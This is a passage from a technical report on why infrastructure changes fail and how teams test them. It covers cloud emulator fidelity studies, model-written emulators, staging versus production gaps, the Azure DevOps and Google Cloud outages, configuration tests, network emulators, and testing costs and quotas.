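Zodiac then tests each candidate rule at the provider. It deploys a configuration that follows the rule, then edits it to break the rule and deploys it again. It accepts the rule if the original works and the edited version fails. The edit should break only one rule, because otherwise a different broken rule could have caused the failure. To test whether a network can hold only one gateway, for example, Zodiac has to add a second gateway. Azure also allows only one gateway per subnet, so the second gateway needs its own subnet, whose addresses must not overlap with the first subnet's. A constraint solver finds edits that meet these conditions.

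Zodiac confirmed more than 500 rules for 52 popular types of Azure resource. Using these rules, the researchers found faults in over 200 public Terraform projects and helped fix four of Azure's own usage examples. Anyone can now check for those faults without contacting Azure.

But Zodiac could confirm the rules only by deploying to Azure, and somebody would have to repeat the work whenever Azure changed them. The list contains only rules that fit a template, for resources that often appear in public code. Zodiac tests a rule by checking whether deployment fails, so it cannot find a setting that deploys without error but does the wrong thing, like the Redis password file.

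### How faithful are emulators?

An engineer can use an emulator instead of listing rules, and the team then doesn't have to write its own mocks. A unit test for infrastructure written in a general-purpose language needs a mock for every resource, and according to *Automated Infrastructure as Code Program Testing* (2024), these mocks easily become more complex than the program they test.

In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* (2025), Mazhar, Alam and colleagues measured how closely two emulators match the real services. Azurite is Microsoft's own emulator for Azure storage, and LocalStack is another company's emulator for many AWS services. The researchers used differential testing, which meant sending the same sequences of mostly valid requests to the emulator and the cloud, then comparing both the replies and the data that each stored afterwards.

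They counted an API (here, one kind of request, such as "delete this container") as discrepant if the two systems ever behaved differently. Across five services, 94 of the 255 APIs (37 per cent) were discrepant. The share ranged from 7 per cent for Azure's table storage to 51 per cent for DynamoDB, an AWS database.

The researchers found 98 discrepancies in those APIs and sorted them by the harm they do. In 35 cases, code could pass its tests on the emulator and then fail in production. For instance, Azurite accepts an upload from a badly formed web address, while Azure rejects it. Another 45 could cause false alarms, where the emulator rejects a request that the cloud accepts. For example, LocalStack misapplies S3's regional rules and refuses a valid request to configure a bucket. The other 18 make faults harder to diagnose. If a program asks for too many messages from a queue, Azure returns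 an error stating that the number must be between 1 and 32, but Azurite returns only "Bad Request".

Seven discrepancies didn't show up in the replies. When a program asks Azure to restore a deleted storage container, Azure brings back the container and its contents. Azurite sends the same reply but creates an empty container. A team that tested its recovery procedure on Azurite and checked only the reply would believe the procedure worked.

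The makers' own tests had not caught these problems. They had certified 37 of the 94 discrepant APIs, and 22 of LocalStack's discrepant APIs had passed all five of its testing methods.

### Which gaps can emulator makers close?

Adding up the study's figures for the five services gives the following causes.

| Cause | Discrepancies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features and bugs | 45 | LocalStack does not support DynamoDB's request to create a backup |
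| Incomplete specification | 32 | Azure requires a file lock's identifier to have a certain format; Azurite accepts any text |
| Behaviour outside the specification | 21 | Azure deletes a container gradually; Azurite does it at once |

Bugs are the easiest to fix. Mazhar and colleagues found ten in the emulators, and the makers had confirmed six and fixed five by the time the study appeared. Two of the mismatches were bugs in the cloud. When a program tried to lock a file for far too long, Azure returned an internal server error, while the Azurite emulator correctly returned an error saying the value was invalid. Makers can also add missing features, but they prioritise them by demand, and providers keep releasing new ones.

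Providers are mainly responsible for specifications. Emulator makers generate part of their code from the provider's machine-readable description of its API. The description for Azure's Blob storage constrains the values of only 63 of its 107 parameters, but the real service checks more than that.

Permissions have the same problem. Providers usually describe authorisation requirements in prose, which the generated code doesn't enforce, so the emulators often accept requests that the cloud would deny. This accounted for 8 per cent of the discrepancies. Fuller specifications would help, and providers have some incentive to write them because good emulators attract developers.

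Timing is harder to reproduce. An emulator could wait for a random period before deleting a container, but then the same test might pass on one run and fail on the next, and developers use emulators largely to avoid that. An emulator also runs on one machine, so it cannot show how a service behaves under heavy load or partial failure. Mazhar and colleagues left performance and fault tolerance out of the study for this reason. Even so, one project's stress test failed on LocalStack because LocalStack itself ran out of network connections.

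### Do the gaps affect real tests?

The 37 per cent figure is a share of APIs, and a project may never use the ones that behave differently, or may never use them in a way that triggers the difference. So Mazhar and colleagues also ran the existing tests of ten open-source projects on both the emulators and the cloud. In five of the projects, some tests gave different results.

The ten projects had 893 tests that contact cloud services, and 100 of them gave different results. But 79 of those 100 came from Microsoft's DurableTask and made up 78 per cent of its 101 tests. Many of them recreated a container immediately after deleting it, which always works on Azurite. Across the other nine projects, fewer than 3 per cent of the tests gave different results. A team's risk depends heavily on which requests its code makes, so the team cannot predict it from the average.

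Of the 100 tests, 96 passed on the emulator and failed in the cloud. This is the more dangerous kind of mismatch, because the emulator can hide a fault until release. The 96 figure probably overstates how lenient emulators are, because nine of the ten projects already used emulators in their automated tests. Their developers would have noticed any test that wrongly failed on the emulator and changed or dropped it.

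The researchers advise readers to trust the overall trend more than the exact numbers. The five services also store data, whereas the school's change concerns networks and firewalls.

### Missing APIs and a network that should not disappear

*A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) covers some of the infrastructure services that the emulator study left out. It reports how many AWS APIs are supported by Moto, the emulator that LocalStack uses internally. Moto supported 177 of 571 APIs for EC2 (AWS's service for servers and networks), 39 of 57 for DynamoDB, 15 of 58 for Kubernetes clusters and 5 of 45 for the network firewall. Across the four services, it supported 236 of 731, or about 32 per cent.

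The total makes the problem look worse than it is, because developers use some APIs far more than others. In the ten projects that Mazhar and colleagues studied, the tests used only 43 of Azure's 105 storage APIs. But an infrastructure test needs the emulator to support related requests, such as creating and deleting the same resource. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that the emulator could create a network firewall but not delete one, so a test that tried to remove the firewall it had created would fail.

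Even an API that Moto supports can behave differently from the real one. AWS refuses to delete a virtual network while an internet gateway, its connection to the outside world, is still attached, but Moto allows it. If the school wrote a script to remove its old network and forgot to detach the gateway, the script would run without error on Moto but stop on AWS when it tried to delete the network, possibly after deleting other things.

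### Emulators that a language model writes

AWS has about 240 services, and people write emulators for them by hand. Bhatnagar and colleagues propose having a language model write the emulators from the provider's documentation.

The model describes each resource as a state machine, meaning a set of stored values and the requests that can change them. A public internet address, for example, has a status, a region and perhaps a network card. A request to attach a card checks that the card is in the same region, then updates both resources. A request to delete the address succeeds only if no card is attached. The model writes these descriptions in a small language with four operations: read a value, write a value, require a condition, and trigger a change in another resource. A separate program runs these descriptions as an emulator.

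This makes some errors easy to detect. A request that only reads a resource must not change it, and a resource must not be deleted until everything inside it is gone. If a description breaks such a rule, the model has to correct it.

The documentation may be incomplete or out of date, so the researchers add a step called alignment. They derive test sequences from the conditions in the state machines, run each sequence on both the emulator and the real cloud, and have the model revise the emulator where the results differ. Like Zodiac, this method needs access to the provider's cloud when the checker is built, but not each time an engineer uses it.

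The researchers tested a prototype with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 12 sequences of AWS requests: four that created resources, four that updated them and four that covered edge cases. When the model wrote ordinary emulator code straight from the documentation, the replies matched AWS's in 3 of 12 sequences. With state machines, the replies matched in 11, and the one mismatch was an edge case. The ordinary code reported success when a program tried to start a server that was already running, where AWS returns an error. It also missed the gateway check when deleting a network, as the handwritten emulator does.

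The prototype supports all 45 firewall APIs, but the researchers tested its accuracy on only 12 sequences, which is too few to show how accurate the method is. They compared it with handwritten emulators only on the number of APIs supported, so its result of 11 out of 12 doesn't show that it is more accurate than LocalStack. They also don't claim that alignment will find every difference.

With this approach, a model that reads prose could pick up the authorisation requirements that current emulators miss. Only alignment can reveal behaviour that the documentation omits, which may include how long a deletion takes.

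In *MIRAGE*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to answer requests in place of a real service during tests of small web applications. When the model had the service's source code, its answers were faithful in 93 per cent of 110 scenarios. When it had only the calling program and records of past traffic, the figure fell to 18 per cent, and a stronger model helped only slightly. Cloud providers keep their source code private, but they publish far more documentation than Zhang's model had, so a model standing in for AWS could score much higher than 18 per cent.

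Project Vera's *No More Manual Mocks* (2026), a summary by the same researchers as the learned-emulator paper, suggests using such emulators to train AI agents to manage cloud infrastructure. An agent trained this way would also learn the emulator's mistakes, and such mistakes also affect the scores in benchmarks that use an emulator to evaluate infrastructure code.

Even a perfect emulator of AWS would start out empty, so the school's engineer would have to recreate the account inside it, including anything the configuration doesn't mention. *Hybrid Fuzzing of Infrastructure as Code Programs*, by Coppa, Sokolowski and Salvaneschi, also lists the unknown state of existing resources as one reason infrastructure programs are hard to test.

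### Dividing tests between the emulator and the cloud

Another option is to use an emulator only where it is reliable. Mazhar and colleagues built a tool, ET, that makes this choice for each test. ET first runs the test on the emulator and monitors the requests the test makes. It can then apply either or both of two policies.

One policy uses a list of APIs known to behave differently in the cloud. If the test used any of them, ET discards the result and repeats the test in the cloud. The other policy needs no such list. ET records the exact sequence of requests and replies, and repeats the test in the cloud if the sequence is new. If the cloud gives the same result, ET adds the sequence to a safe list and skips the cloud the next time that sequence occurs.

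The researchers tried ET on five successive versions of each of five projects that use Azure, and measured how many requests to the cloud it avoided. With both policies together, it avoided all of them for one project, 99 per cent for another, 47 and 30 per cent for two more, and none for DurableTask, the project with the most misleading emulator results. Every DurableTask test used at least one discrepant API, and the order of requests varied too much for the safe list to help. The money saved on the other projects depends on the provider's prices.

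ET uses the emulator unless the list gives a reason not to, so its results depend on the quality of the list. The researchers built the list by running a request generator for more than ten hours on each emulator until it found nothing new, and they don't claim it is complete. They kept the emulator and the cloud services at the same versions throughout. If Azure later changed how it handled a sequence on the safe list, ET would still skip the cloud and miss the change.

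### Making some errors impossible

Other researchers try to prevent mistakes instead of detecting them. In Vollmer's faulty example, the Lambda function needed the bucket's name and permission to use the bucket, while separate infrastructure code created the bucket and granted the permission. Either piece of code could change without the other, and no compiler checked that they agreed.

In Vollmer's design, one interface file determines both the infrastructure and the operations available to the function. The function is compiled into a WebAssembly component, a program that runs in a sealed environment and can use only the outside functions listed in that file. One tool reads the file and generates the infrastructure code for the buckets, the Lambda function and the exact permissions the function needs. A second program, the runtime, reads the same file when the function starts and gives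 the component an operation that writes only to the named bucket.

The component's code contains no bucket name, so it can't contain the wrong one, and the engineer can't forget a permission that the tool generates. With ordinary infrastructure code, both mistakes passed every check before deployment. The component also can't contact other AWS services, because it has no network access and can't find credentials for them. In the ordinary version, the function could contact them without anyone noticing, which is a security problem.

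The approach is slower than running an ordinary compiled program. In Vollmer's measurements, the component typically took 106 milliseconds to start, compared with 5, although compiling the component in advance cut this to about 13. Sorting a million numbers took 1.5 times as long.

Vollmer tested only one small case, a function that writes files to S3, and has no data on how often such mistakes happen. Critics could argue that good practice already prevents most of them. Tests, not a proof, support the guarantee that the permissions match what the function does, and a bug in the runtime could undo the security benefit.

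The provider's rules about the bucket itself still apply. Bucket names must be unique across AWS, and in this design the interface file contains the name, so the school would need separate builds for its test and live sites. If another AWS customer had already taken the name, the school would still find out only when it applied the change.

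## Why do changes that work in staging fail in production?

Many teams avoid an emulator's errors by testing on the real provider in a staging environment, a second set of infrastructure that resembles production. They apply each change there before applying it to the live system. Suppose the school sets up staging in a separate AWS account, with its own network, server and database. AWS enforces the same rules in both accounts, so a database name that is too long will fail in staging, without affecting students.

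A change can still work in staging and fail in production, because the outcome often depends on something that only production has.

### How staging differs from production

The most obvious difference is the amount of data. The school's staging database holds 200 invented enrolments, while the live one holds nine years of records. Suppose a change requires copying the database to a new machine at 100 megabytes a second. The copy finishes almost at once in staging. If the live database is 500 gigabytes, the copy takes about 83 minutes, and students can't enrol in the meantime. The staging test shows that the procedure works but not how long the site will be down.

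Staging data can also be too new to test a change. If the school adds a rule that deletes backups after 90 days, the rule does nothing in a staging account that is three weeks old, whether or not the engineer wrote it correctly.

Staging also gets little traffic. A few engineers click through the staging site, while 3,000 students may open the live one on the first morning of term. A limit of 100 database connections at a time would pass every ordinary test in staging.

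Teams rarely pay for as many machines in staging as in production, so some limits show up only at full scale. Suppose an engineer puts the web servers in an AWS subnet with a /28 address range, which has 16 addresses. AWS reserves five addresses in every subnet, which leaves 11. Staging runs two servers without trouble, but production adds servers as demand grows and fails to start the twelfth.

Production also accumulates exceptions, such as the port that the school's on-call engineer opened by hand. Some are deliberate. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, connects its data centres to several outside cloud providers, and *Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the routing rules for these connections differ between regions. Tests in a faithful copy of one region might therefore not predict how a change behaves in another.

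Engineers often have full permissions in the staging account but limited ones in production, and a company may apply stricter security rules to the production account, which holds customers' data. AWS can therefore reject a change in production that worked in staging, such as one that creates a new access role.

People connect other systems to production without recording it. For example, the accounts office's nightly export reads from the live database, and nobody would think to set up a second one for staging.

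### Why teams don't copy production in full

A complete copy would remove most of these differences, but it is expensive to build and run. *Opaque Service Virtualisation* (Versteeg, Grundy and colleagues, 2016) explains that testers in large organisations can't use production itself because they might disrupt it. Such organisations often keep a close replica, but so many teams want to use it that each developer gets limited access, which can delay releases. Copies on virtual machines are slow to set up and maintain, and their configuration is likely to differ from production's. Versteeg and one of the five co-authors worked for a company that sold software for imitating such systems, so they had a commercial reason to stress the problem, but the expense is hard to dispute.

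Copying production data into staging can also expose personal information. A copy of the school's database contains every student's name, address and payments, and staging is usually open to more people and less well protected than production. The school could replace the personal details with invented ones, but tidy replacements remove the unusual values that often break a change, such as a surname with an apostrophe or an address four times the normal length.

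A staging copy of production settings also goes out of date. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that engineers at Facebook commit thousands of configuration changes a day. A copy made in the morning could be thousands of changes behind by night.

Teams build each short-lived environment, such as a test cluster in Atlassian's pipeline, from the current configuration, so it doesn't go stale, and they pay for it only while the tests run. However, it starts with no old data, exceptions or unlisted dependents.

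### The Azure DevOps outage in South Brazil

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where software teams store code and run automated builds. On 24 May 2023 it went down in the South Brazil region for more than ten hours, from 12:10 to 22:31 UTC.

The fault was in a background job that deletes old snapshots of production databases. Microsoft's engineers sometimes take these snapshots, for instance to investigate a problem that a customer has reported. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo* quotes the post-mortem by Eric Mattingly, a principal software engineering manager at Microsoft. His team had replaced an outdated set of packages for managing Azure with its successor, which meant swapping old calls for new ones in a large batch of mechanical edits. One edit put the wrong call in the snapshot job, so the job would delete the server that hosted a database instead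 of the database itself.

Microsoft first ran the new version internally without trouble. The job makes its delete call only when it finds a snapshot past a certain age, and the internal environment evidently had none, since otherwise the job would have deleted a server there. The South Brazil environment did have one, so the job deleted the server and with it all seventeen production databases for that part of the service, as WinBuzzer's *Major Microsoft Azure Outage in Brazil Caused by Typo* (2023) reports.

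The internal release tested much of the update under real use, but it couldn't test the clean-up job, which had nothing to clean up. An engineer would have found the mistake by creating a server with two databases, making one look like an old snapshot, running the job and checking whether the other database survived. But someone had to think of that test, and the faulty edit was one of many that looked alike.

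According to Techzine, the databases had different backup configurations, and reconciling the backups also slowed the recovery. Azure customers can't restore a deleted database server themselves, so the team had to rely on Azure's engineers.

A background job can also skip the stages of a release. Brian Harry of Microsoft wrote about an earlier incident in which a clean-up job deleted DNS entries, the records that connect a site's name to its address. Microsoft's rule was that every change should go first to the part of the service that Harry's own team used, but the job deleted entries across the whole service at once.

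### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

The faulty code in the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 had been rolled out region by region before it ran for the first time. It was part of a new feature in Service Control, the system that checks requests to Google Cloud against policies and quotas. The feature was added on 29 May, according to the copy of Google's incident report that Ventrata posted on its status page.

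Google released the code one region at a time so that a fault would show up in one region before it could harm the others. But the faulty part ran only when Service Control read a certain kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the rollout, so the code reached every region without causing an error.

Two weeks later, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy change of that kind, with some fields left blank by mistake, went into the tables that Service Control reads. Google manages quotas globally, so its database copied the change to every region within seconds, according to passages of the report quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). In each region, Service Control read the blank fields and ran the new code, which tried to use a value that didn't exist. The code had no error handling for this, so Service Control crashed, restarted, and crashed again. Pingoru, an outage-monitoring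 service, lists the incident as starting about six minutes after the policy change and lasting 7 hours 27 minutes (*Google Cloud incident*, 2025).

The regional rollout covered only the code, and the data that triggered the fault reached every region faster than a person could have reacted.

In its report, Google blames the missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time. With a flag, Google would have enabled the feature region by region, starting with its own internal projects. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes the company's claim that staging would have caught the problem if the code had been behind a flag. That seems likely only if the trial had included a policy with blank fields, because the new code would presumably have handled a complete policy without crashing. The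 flag would at least have limited how many projects and regions used the new check.

Google could also have found this bug with a unit test that gave the function a policy with a blank field, which would have crashed it even on a laptop. In both outages, the condition that needed testing is obvious in hindsight, but before the release it was one of a very large number that someone could have tried.

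### Running existing tests with production's settings

A program with 20 on-off settings can run in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing them all is impractical, but production uses only a few at any moment. Ordinary test suites mostly miss even those because, as *Ctest4J* (2024) describes, a project's tests normally run with its default settings.

Sun and colleagues proposed Ctests, ordinary software tests that read their settings from production, because so many failures follow configuration changes. They cite figures showing that such changes triggered 16 per cent of service-level incidents at Facebook, and that faulty configuration was the second largest cause of disruption in one of Google's main services. In the hundreds of incidents they had analysed, trivial mistakes such as typos were rare, because teams already review and validate their changes. More often, a valid new value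 exposed an old bug or broke an undocumented rule.

The method reuses tests developers have already written. Programs usually read their settings through a few functions, so the researchers changed those functions to load the values the team uses, or is about to use, in production. Some tests then fail only because developers wrote them assuming a particular value. To find these, the researchers ran each test with several valid values of each setting. If a test failed on a valid value because of such an assumption, they stopped using it to check that setting. When an engineer changes a setting, only the tests that read it need to run.

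For example, a user of HBase, a database that spreads its data over many machines, chose 2 for a setting that should be between 0 and 1. HBase accepted the value and ran slowly. An existing test of the calculation that used this setting passed with the default value but failed with 2.

The researchers generated 7,974 Ctests from the test suites of five open-source systems, including HBase and the file system HDFS. They reproduced 64 real failures that users had reported after configuration changes. For each failure, they used only tests from the software version in which it occurred, to keep the trial fair.

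| Method | Failures detected, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Spellcheck, an existing tool that checks the type of each value | 3 |
| PCheck, an existing tool that checks settings on the deployed system | 41 |
| Ctests, as generated | 51 |
| Ctests, after small manual edits to some tests | 62 |

The figures for the two existing tools are the most they could have detected. In 13 of the 64 cases, the new setting was valid and the bug was in the program. Neither existing tool could find any of these, but Ctests found 11. The two it missed came from a script and a function that no test ran.

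The result of 62 out of 64 is probably better than a team would get in practice, because the researchers already knew which setting had caused each failure and could edit the relevant tests. In a second trial, they put 1,055 wrong values into 392 settings and didn't edit any tests by hand. Ctests missed 300 of the wrong values, or 28 per cent. In about three-quarters of the misses, the tests either never triggered the effect of the wrong value or didn't check for it. In the rest, the software corrected the value or hid its consequences.

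The Ctests also exposed 14 previously unknown bugs, 12 of them more than five years old, in projects that test their code routinely. They revealed undocumented rules too, such as one for an HBase setting that limits the number of threads (tasks that run side by side) for its web pages. A limit of 5 failed because an outside library needed 6, and that number depends on the machine. A limit that works on a small staging server could therefore fail on a larger production one, so Sun and colleagues recommend running Ctests on the same setup as production.

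Large test suites take time to run, so Cheng, Zhang and colleagues later studied which Ctests to run first. The method also requires the program's code and a good set of tests. The school could use it for a database it runs itself, but not for a change to an AWS network, because AWS doesn't give customers its tests. Google had Service Control's code and could in principle have run the service's tests with the new policy before inserting it. That would have exposed the blank fields if one of the tests reached the new check.

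### Copying a whole network in software

Microsoft has built copies of its production network, where a bad change can cut off many services at once. Microsoft's *Eliminating network downtime* describes a network of tens of thousands of devices from dozens of manufacturers. A two-year study of outages at the major cloud providers convinced the company's researchers that trying changes on an identical network would reveal most problems. A physical duplicate would have been too expensive, and Microsoft had no room for one.

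*CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to check network operations in advance. The system runs the manufacturers' own device software on virtual machines, connects them in the same layout as the real network, and loads the production configurations. Emulators such as LocalStack instead imitate the cloud provider's code, because their makers can't run it.

Engineers used CrystalNet to prepare to move Azure's regional networks to a new design while customer traffic kept flowing. They found several bugs in their tools and scripts, and Microsoft reports that the final plan caused no incidents. It also reports no typing mistakes during the move, which the engineers attributed to practising on CrystalNet's copy of the network. These are Microsoft's claims about its own tool, and it gives no figures for similar moves without CrystalNet.

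In a talk about moving more than 30 Microsoft regions, Lee (2019) said engineers used to test a few devices in a lab, apply the written procedure in production, and reverse it if it failed. Lee called this unacceptable for a service that customers use around the clock. With an emulated copy of about 5,000 routers, a team could run the whole procedure, reset the copy, try another version and train colleagues.

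A full copy of a production network is expensive to run, even in software. ByteDance's emulator, Crescent, runs manufacturers' software, and some of its device images need 16 gigabytes of memory each. Another emulator, CrystalNet, saves money by calculating a boundary around the devices that a change affects and emulating only those inside it.

Gao and colleagues tested that idea against ByteDance's past incidents and concluded that the boundary would be unsafe there. About a third of roughly a hundred network incidents over three years followed network changes. CrystalNet's method assumes that devices rarely rewrite the list of networks a route passes through, but ByteDance's devices do this often, and such rewriting played a part in 15 per cent of the incidents that followed changes. The method also extends the copy mainly upwards, towards the core of the network, but 55 per cent of these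 incidents involved more than one data centre, and catching them would have required copying devices lower down as well. About 10 per cent had both features, so the method could have missed about 60 per cent in total. Since the sample was only a few dozen incidents at one company, this doesn't show that the boundary fails elsewhere.

Crescent instead always includes the core devices, where more than 90 per cent of the incidents following changes began, and a sample of the more uniform devices below them. Together, these make up less than 2 per cent of the network. The sample represents the remaining devices only if they have standard configurations, which ByteDance checks regularly.

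A staging copy of a network needs to run the switch manufacturer's software, as one incident shows. An operator took traffic off a switch by disabling a group of connections, then enabled the group again. On that manufacturer's switches, disabling a group also deletes the configuration lines that assign connections to it, and enabling it doesn't restore them. One connection lost a rule that made its route look longer, so all the traffic took that route and congested the link. Undocumented differences between manufacturers played a part in 30 per cent of the incidents that followed changes.

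ByteDance introduced Crescent in the second half of 2020 and made it compulsory for critical changes in mid-2022. Incidents per thousand changes fell steadily over this period, while the number of switches grew 7.5 times. Without a comparison group, it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to Crescent, since operators also gained experience and the company may have improved other procedures.

Crescent doesn't carry real traffic, so it can't show congestion, delays or uneven load. It can't reproduce hardware faults either. A very accurate copy can also be mistaken for the original. In one case, emulated devices sent their logs to the production monitoring system, which treated them as real and reported many broken links. The operators spent a lot of effort finding the cause.

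### The case for testing in production

Some practitioners conclude that no copy of production will be good enough, and that a team should instead test each change on one production server or region, watch for errors, and extend the change if nothing goes wrong. Rickard argues in *Why Do Configuration Changes Cause Outages?* that some configuration can't be tested beforehand, particularly the settings that direct traffic across the internet, and gives the example of the Facebook outage that followed a bad routing change. He writes that "all staging environments are wrong, but some are useful", and recommends gradual changes that a team can reverse, preferably automatically.

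LaunchDarkly's *Testing configs in production* presents a talk in which TR Jordan of the start-up Turbine Labs argues for the same approach. LaunchDarkly sells feature flags, so it benefits when teams adopt this practice. The argument is still strong, because only production has the real traffic, the old records and the unlisted dependents. In the Azure DevOps case, releasing in stages also limited the damage to one region.

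The main drawback of gradual release is that real users encounter faults first. Gradual release also detects only the faults that occur while someone is watching, and Google's code did not run in any region until two weeks after its release. A network fault may stay hidden until a cable fails. ByteDance therefore regularly loads its latest production configurations into Crescent and simulates broken links and devices, which avoids the risk to customers of breaking them in production. These simulations found a border device missing a critical setting, which could have caused traffic to loop after certain failures.

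Microsoft's network engineers rejected trials in production, while its Azure DevOps team released changes first to its own staff and then to one group of customers at a time. The two policies are compatible because the systems differ. A web service can run a new version in one region while the others keep the old one, but a bad route in a core network can affect regions that nobody meant to change.

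### Matching the test to the change

The better method depends on whether the team can split up and reverse the change, and on which part of production determines the outcome. The school might sort its changes as follows.

| Change | Where to try it first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new disk image for ten web servers | Production, on one server | Real requests test it, and the engineer can restore the old image |
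| A compulsory new column in nine years of enrolments | A restored backup with restricted access | Old rows decide the outcome, and a failure could damage them |
| New routes between all the school's networks | A copy of the network | The change affects everything at once |
| A job that deletes old snapshots | A copy that includes an old snapshot | The job does nothing without one, and a mistaken deletion is hard to undo |

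Many changes need testing both on a copy and in production. After testing the snapshot job on a copy, the engineer could run it in production in a mode that only lists what it would delete. If the list included a server instead of a snapshot, the engineer would see a mistake like Microsoft's before the job deleted anything.

Moving the school's database into a private network is harder to test. The school can't move half of a database, and a copy doesn't include the accounts office's export. However, the engineer can record which computers connect to the production database for a month before the move, without changing anything. That record would show the nightly export about 30 times, but it would probably miss an export that runs once a year, when the school closes its accounts.

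## How do cost, time and quotas limit testing?

The school's engineer can record a month of database connections at almost no cost because the database is already running. Testing the private network itself requires a second database, which takes time to set up and costs money.

### Seconds against minutes

According to Pulumi's *How to Test Infrastructure as Code*, unit tests with simulated cloud services run in milliseconds, while the alternative, repeatedly deploying, observing and destroying infrastructure, is slow. Pulumi sells an infrastructure tool, but independent measurements support this. For *Automated Infrastructure as Code Program Testing*, Sokolowski, Spielmann and Salvaneschi timed several tests of a small program that publishes a web page on AWS, then added a database to the program and timed the tests again, running each one ten times.

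| Test | Web page only, average | With a database, average |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test with simulated resources | 2.9 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Preview, which lists the planned changes | 3.5 seconds | 8.4 seconds |
| Live deployment, check and deletion | 62 seconds | 266 seconds |

The unit test took seconds, probably because that time includes starting the testing tool. Adding the database hardly slowed it, since the test never contacts AWS.

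Many databases take longer to create than the one in that trial. Huawei Cloud's *How Long Does It Take to Create an RDS for MySQL Instance?*, which the provider updated in August 2025, and a similar page from Huawei Cloud on other databases give these times:

| Resource | Time to create |
|---|---|
| MySQL or PostgreSQL database, with or without a standby (a copy that takes over after a failure) | 5 to 7 minutes |
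| Read replica (a copy that only answers queries) of an empty PostgreSQL database | 7 to 8 minutes |
| Read replica of a MySQL database, in the same zone | About 15 minutes |
| SQL Server database without a standby | 12 to 15 minutes |
| SQL Server database with a standby | 15 to 18 minutes |

The provider warns that most read replicas take longer to create when the original holds more data, so a trial on a small database will underestimate the wait in production. These times are for one provider. If a new AWS database takes 20 minutes, digitalronin's figure, and checking it and deleting everything takes 5 more, the school's live test would take 25 minutes.

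### Deleting the test resources

Deleting resources is complicated because they depend on one another. AWS's web console will delete a virtual network along with everything inside it, but Atlassian's engineers found that the command-line tool deletes a network only when it is empty. A script therefore has to delete things in the right order, such as servers before the firewall groups they use, and somebody has to update the script whenever the infrastructure changes.

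Terraform works out the deletion order itself, but Atlassian's team still had trouble with it. An interrupted run could leave errors in the state file that an engineer had to repair by hand. The team had also protected the servers that hold each cluster's records from accidental deletion. That is sensible in production, but in a test it made Terraform's destroy command stop with an error. The command was also slow, because it confirms each deletion before deleting whatever that resource depended on.

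The team therefore switched to its account-wide clean-up tool, which retries until nothing is left. It also kept a few resources that are slow or awkward to create between runs, including its web certificates and the DNS records that validate them. Keeping these resources shortens each run, but the pipeline no longer tests whether the team can create them from scratch.

### What a test run costs

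Money is often a smaller obstacle than people expect. Orleans, a Microsoft project for building programs that run across many machines, has 189 tests that use Azure storage, which together send more than 120,000 requests. Mazhar and colleagues ran all of them 500 times, which they consider a reasonable number for a large project's automated testing, and paid $74.50, or about 15 cents a run.

Storage is cheap to test because Azure charges mainly for requests and the amount of data stored, and tests store little data. Mazhar and colleagues quote between 2 and 13 cents for 10,000 writes, depending on the type of storage. Servers and databases usually cost money for as long as they exist, even when idle, so the cost of testing them depends on how long the test takes.

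Suppose the school's test database costs 20 cents an hour. A 25-minute test costs about 8 cents, and 500 of them cost about $42. A test cluster at $3 an hour would cost $1.25 a run, or $625 for 500 runs. If one run fails on a Friday evening before the clean-up step and nobody notices for 60 hours, the cluster left running adds $180, more than twice the Orleans bill.

The Orleans figure also leaves out people's time. Five hundred runs of 25 minutes take 208 hours. At $60 an hour, an engineer who watched every run would cost the school $12,500. Engineers do other work while they wait, so the real cost is much lower, but it could still easily exceed the $42 for the database.

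Teams often respond by testing less frequently. If the school tested once a night and ten changes had gone in that day, any of the ten could have caused a failure. If only one was responsible, the engineer could find it in at most four more runs, or 100 minutes, by testing half of the remaining changes each time. Mazhar and colleagues describe the same trade-off between frequent tests on the real cloud, which are expensive, and infrequent tests, which let changes pile up into large bundles.

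Cost also limits research. Mazhar and colleagues evaluated their tool, which divides tests between an emulator and the cloud, on only five versions of each project because their cloud credits were limited. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that write AWS infrastructure code, tests the template the code generates but never deploys it. The paper cites the time and resources that deployment takes as a reason.

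Mazhar and colleagues suggest that providers could sell a cheaper cloud for testing. Much of the price of cloud services covers fast hardware and spare copies, which a test of correct behaviour may not need. Providers could run the testing cloud on old machines, or on renewable power that is available only some of the time. This would reduce the cost, but slower machines would probably make tests take longer.

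### Quotas and capacity

A quota is the provider's limit on how many resources or requests an account may use. Suppose the school's account may hold five virtual networks in a region. Production and staging use one each, and three earlier tests crashed before deleting theirs. The next test fails when it tries to create a sixth, even if the engineer's configuration is correct.

Tests can also take capacity away from the live site. Suppose the account may use 100 processors at once, the site is using 40 and a load test is using 50. If the site needs 20 more on the first morning of term, only 10 are available. A test that creates and deletes hundreds of resources could also use up the account's request limit and delay an urgent repair.

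A separate test account prevents both problems, but it has its own quota. If the test account allows 100 processors and production has 10 left, a change that adds 12 will pass the test and fail on release.

Engineers can catch a quota shortfall without a live test by adding the planned resources to production's current use and comparing the total with its quota. The total should reflect the most resources that will exist at once during the change. If Terraform creates ten new servers before it deletes the ten old ones, production temporarily needs room for 20, whereas staging, with two servers, needs room for only four.

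Even an account with a large quota may not get the servers it requests, because the provider also needs enough free machines of the right type in that region at that moment. A test that started two servers on Tuesday is weak evidence that 20 will be available on Friday, especially if another region has failed and its customers are moving their work. An emulator can't test whether machines will be available. A team that can't take the risk can pay to reserve machines in advance, or keep the old servers until the new ones are running.

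Quotas also limit how many tests can run at the same time. Atlassian's team set up several test environments in advance, each with its own network addresses and link to the company network, so that engineers could test different changes in parallel. The extra environments use more resources, but they shorten the wait to run a test.

### How many clean runs are enough?

A live test that passes once might still fail the next time, because permissions can take effect late or a request can time out. A team may therefore want to know how often its release procedure fails.

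Suppose each run fails with probability *p* and no run affects another. The probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

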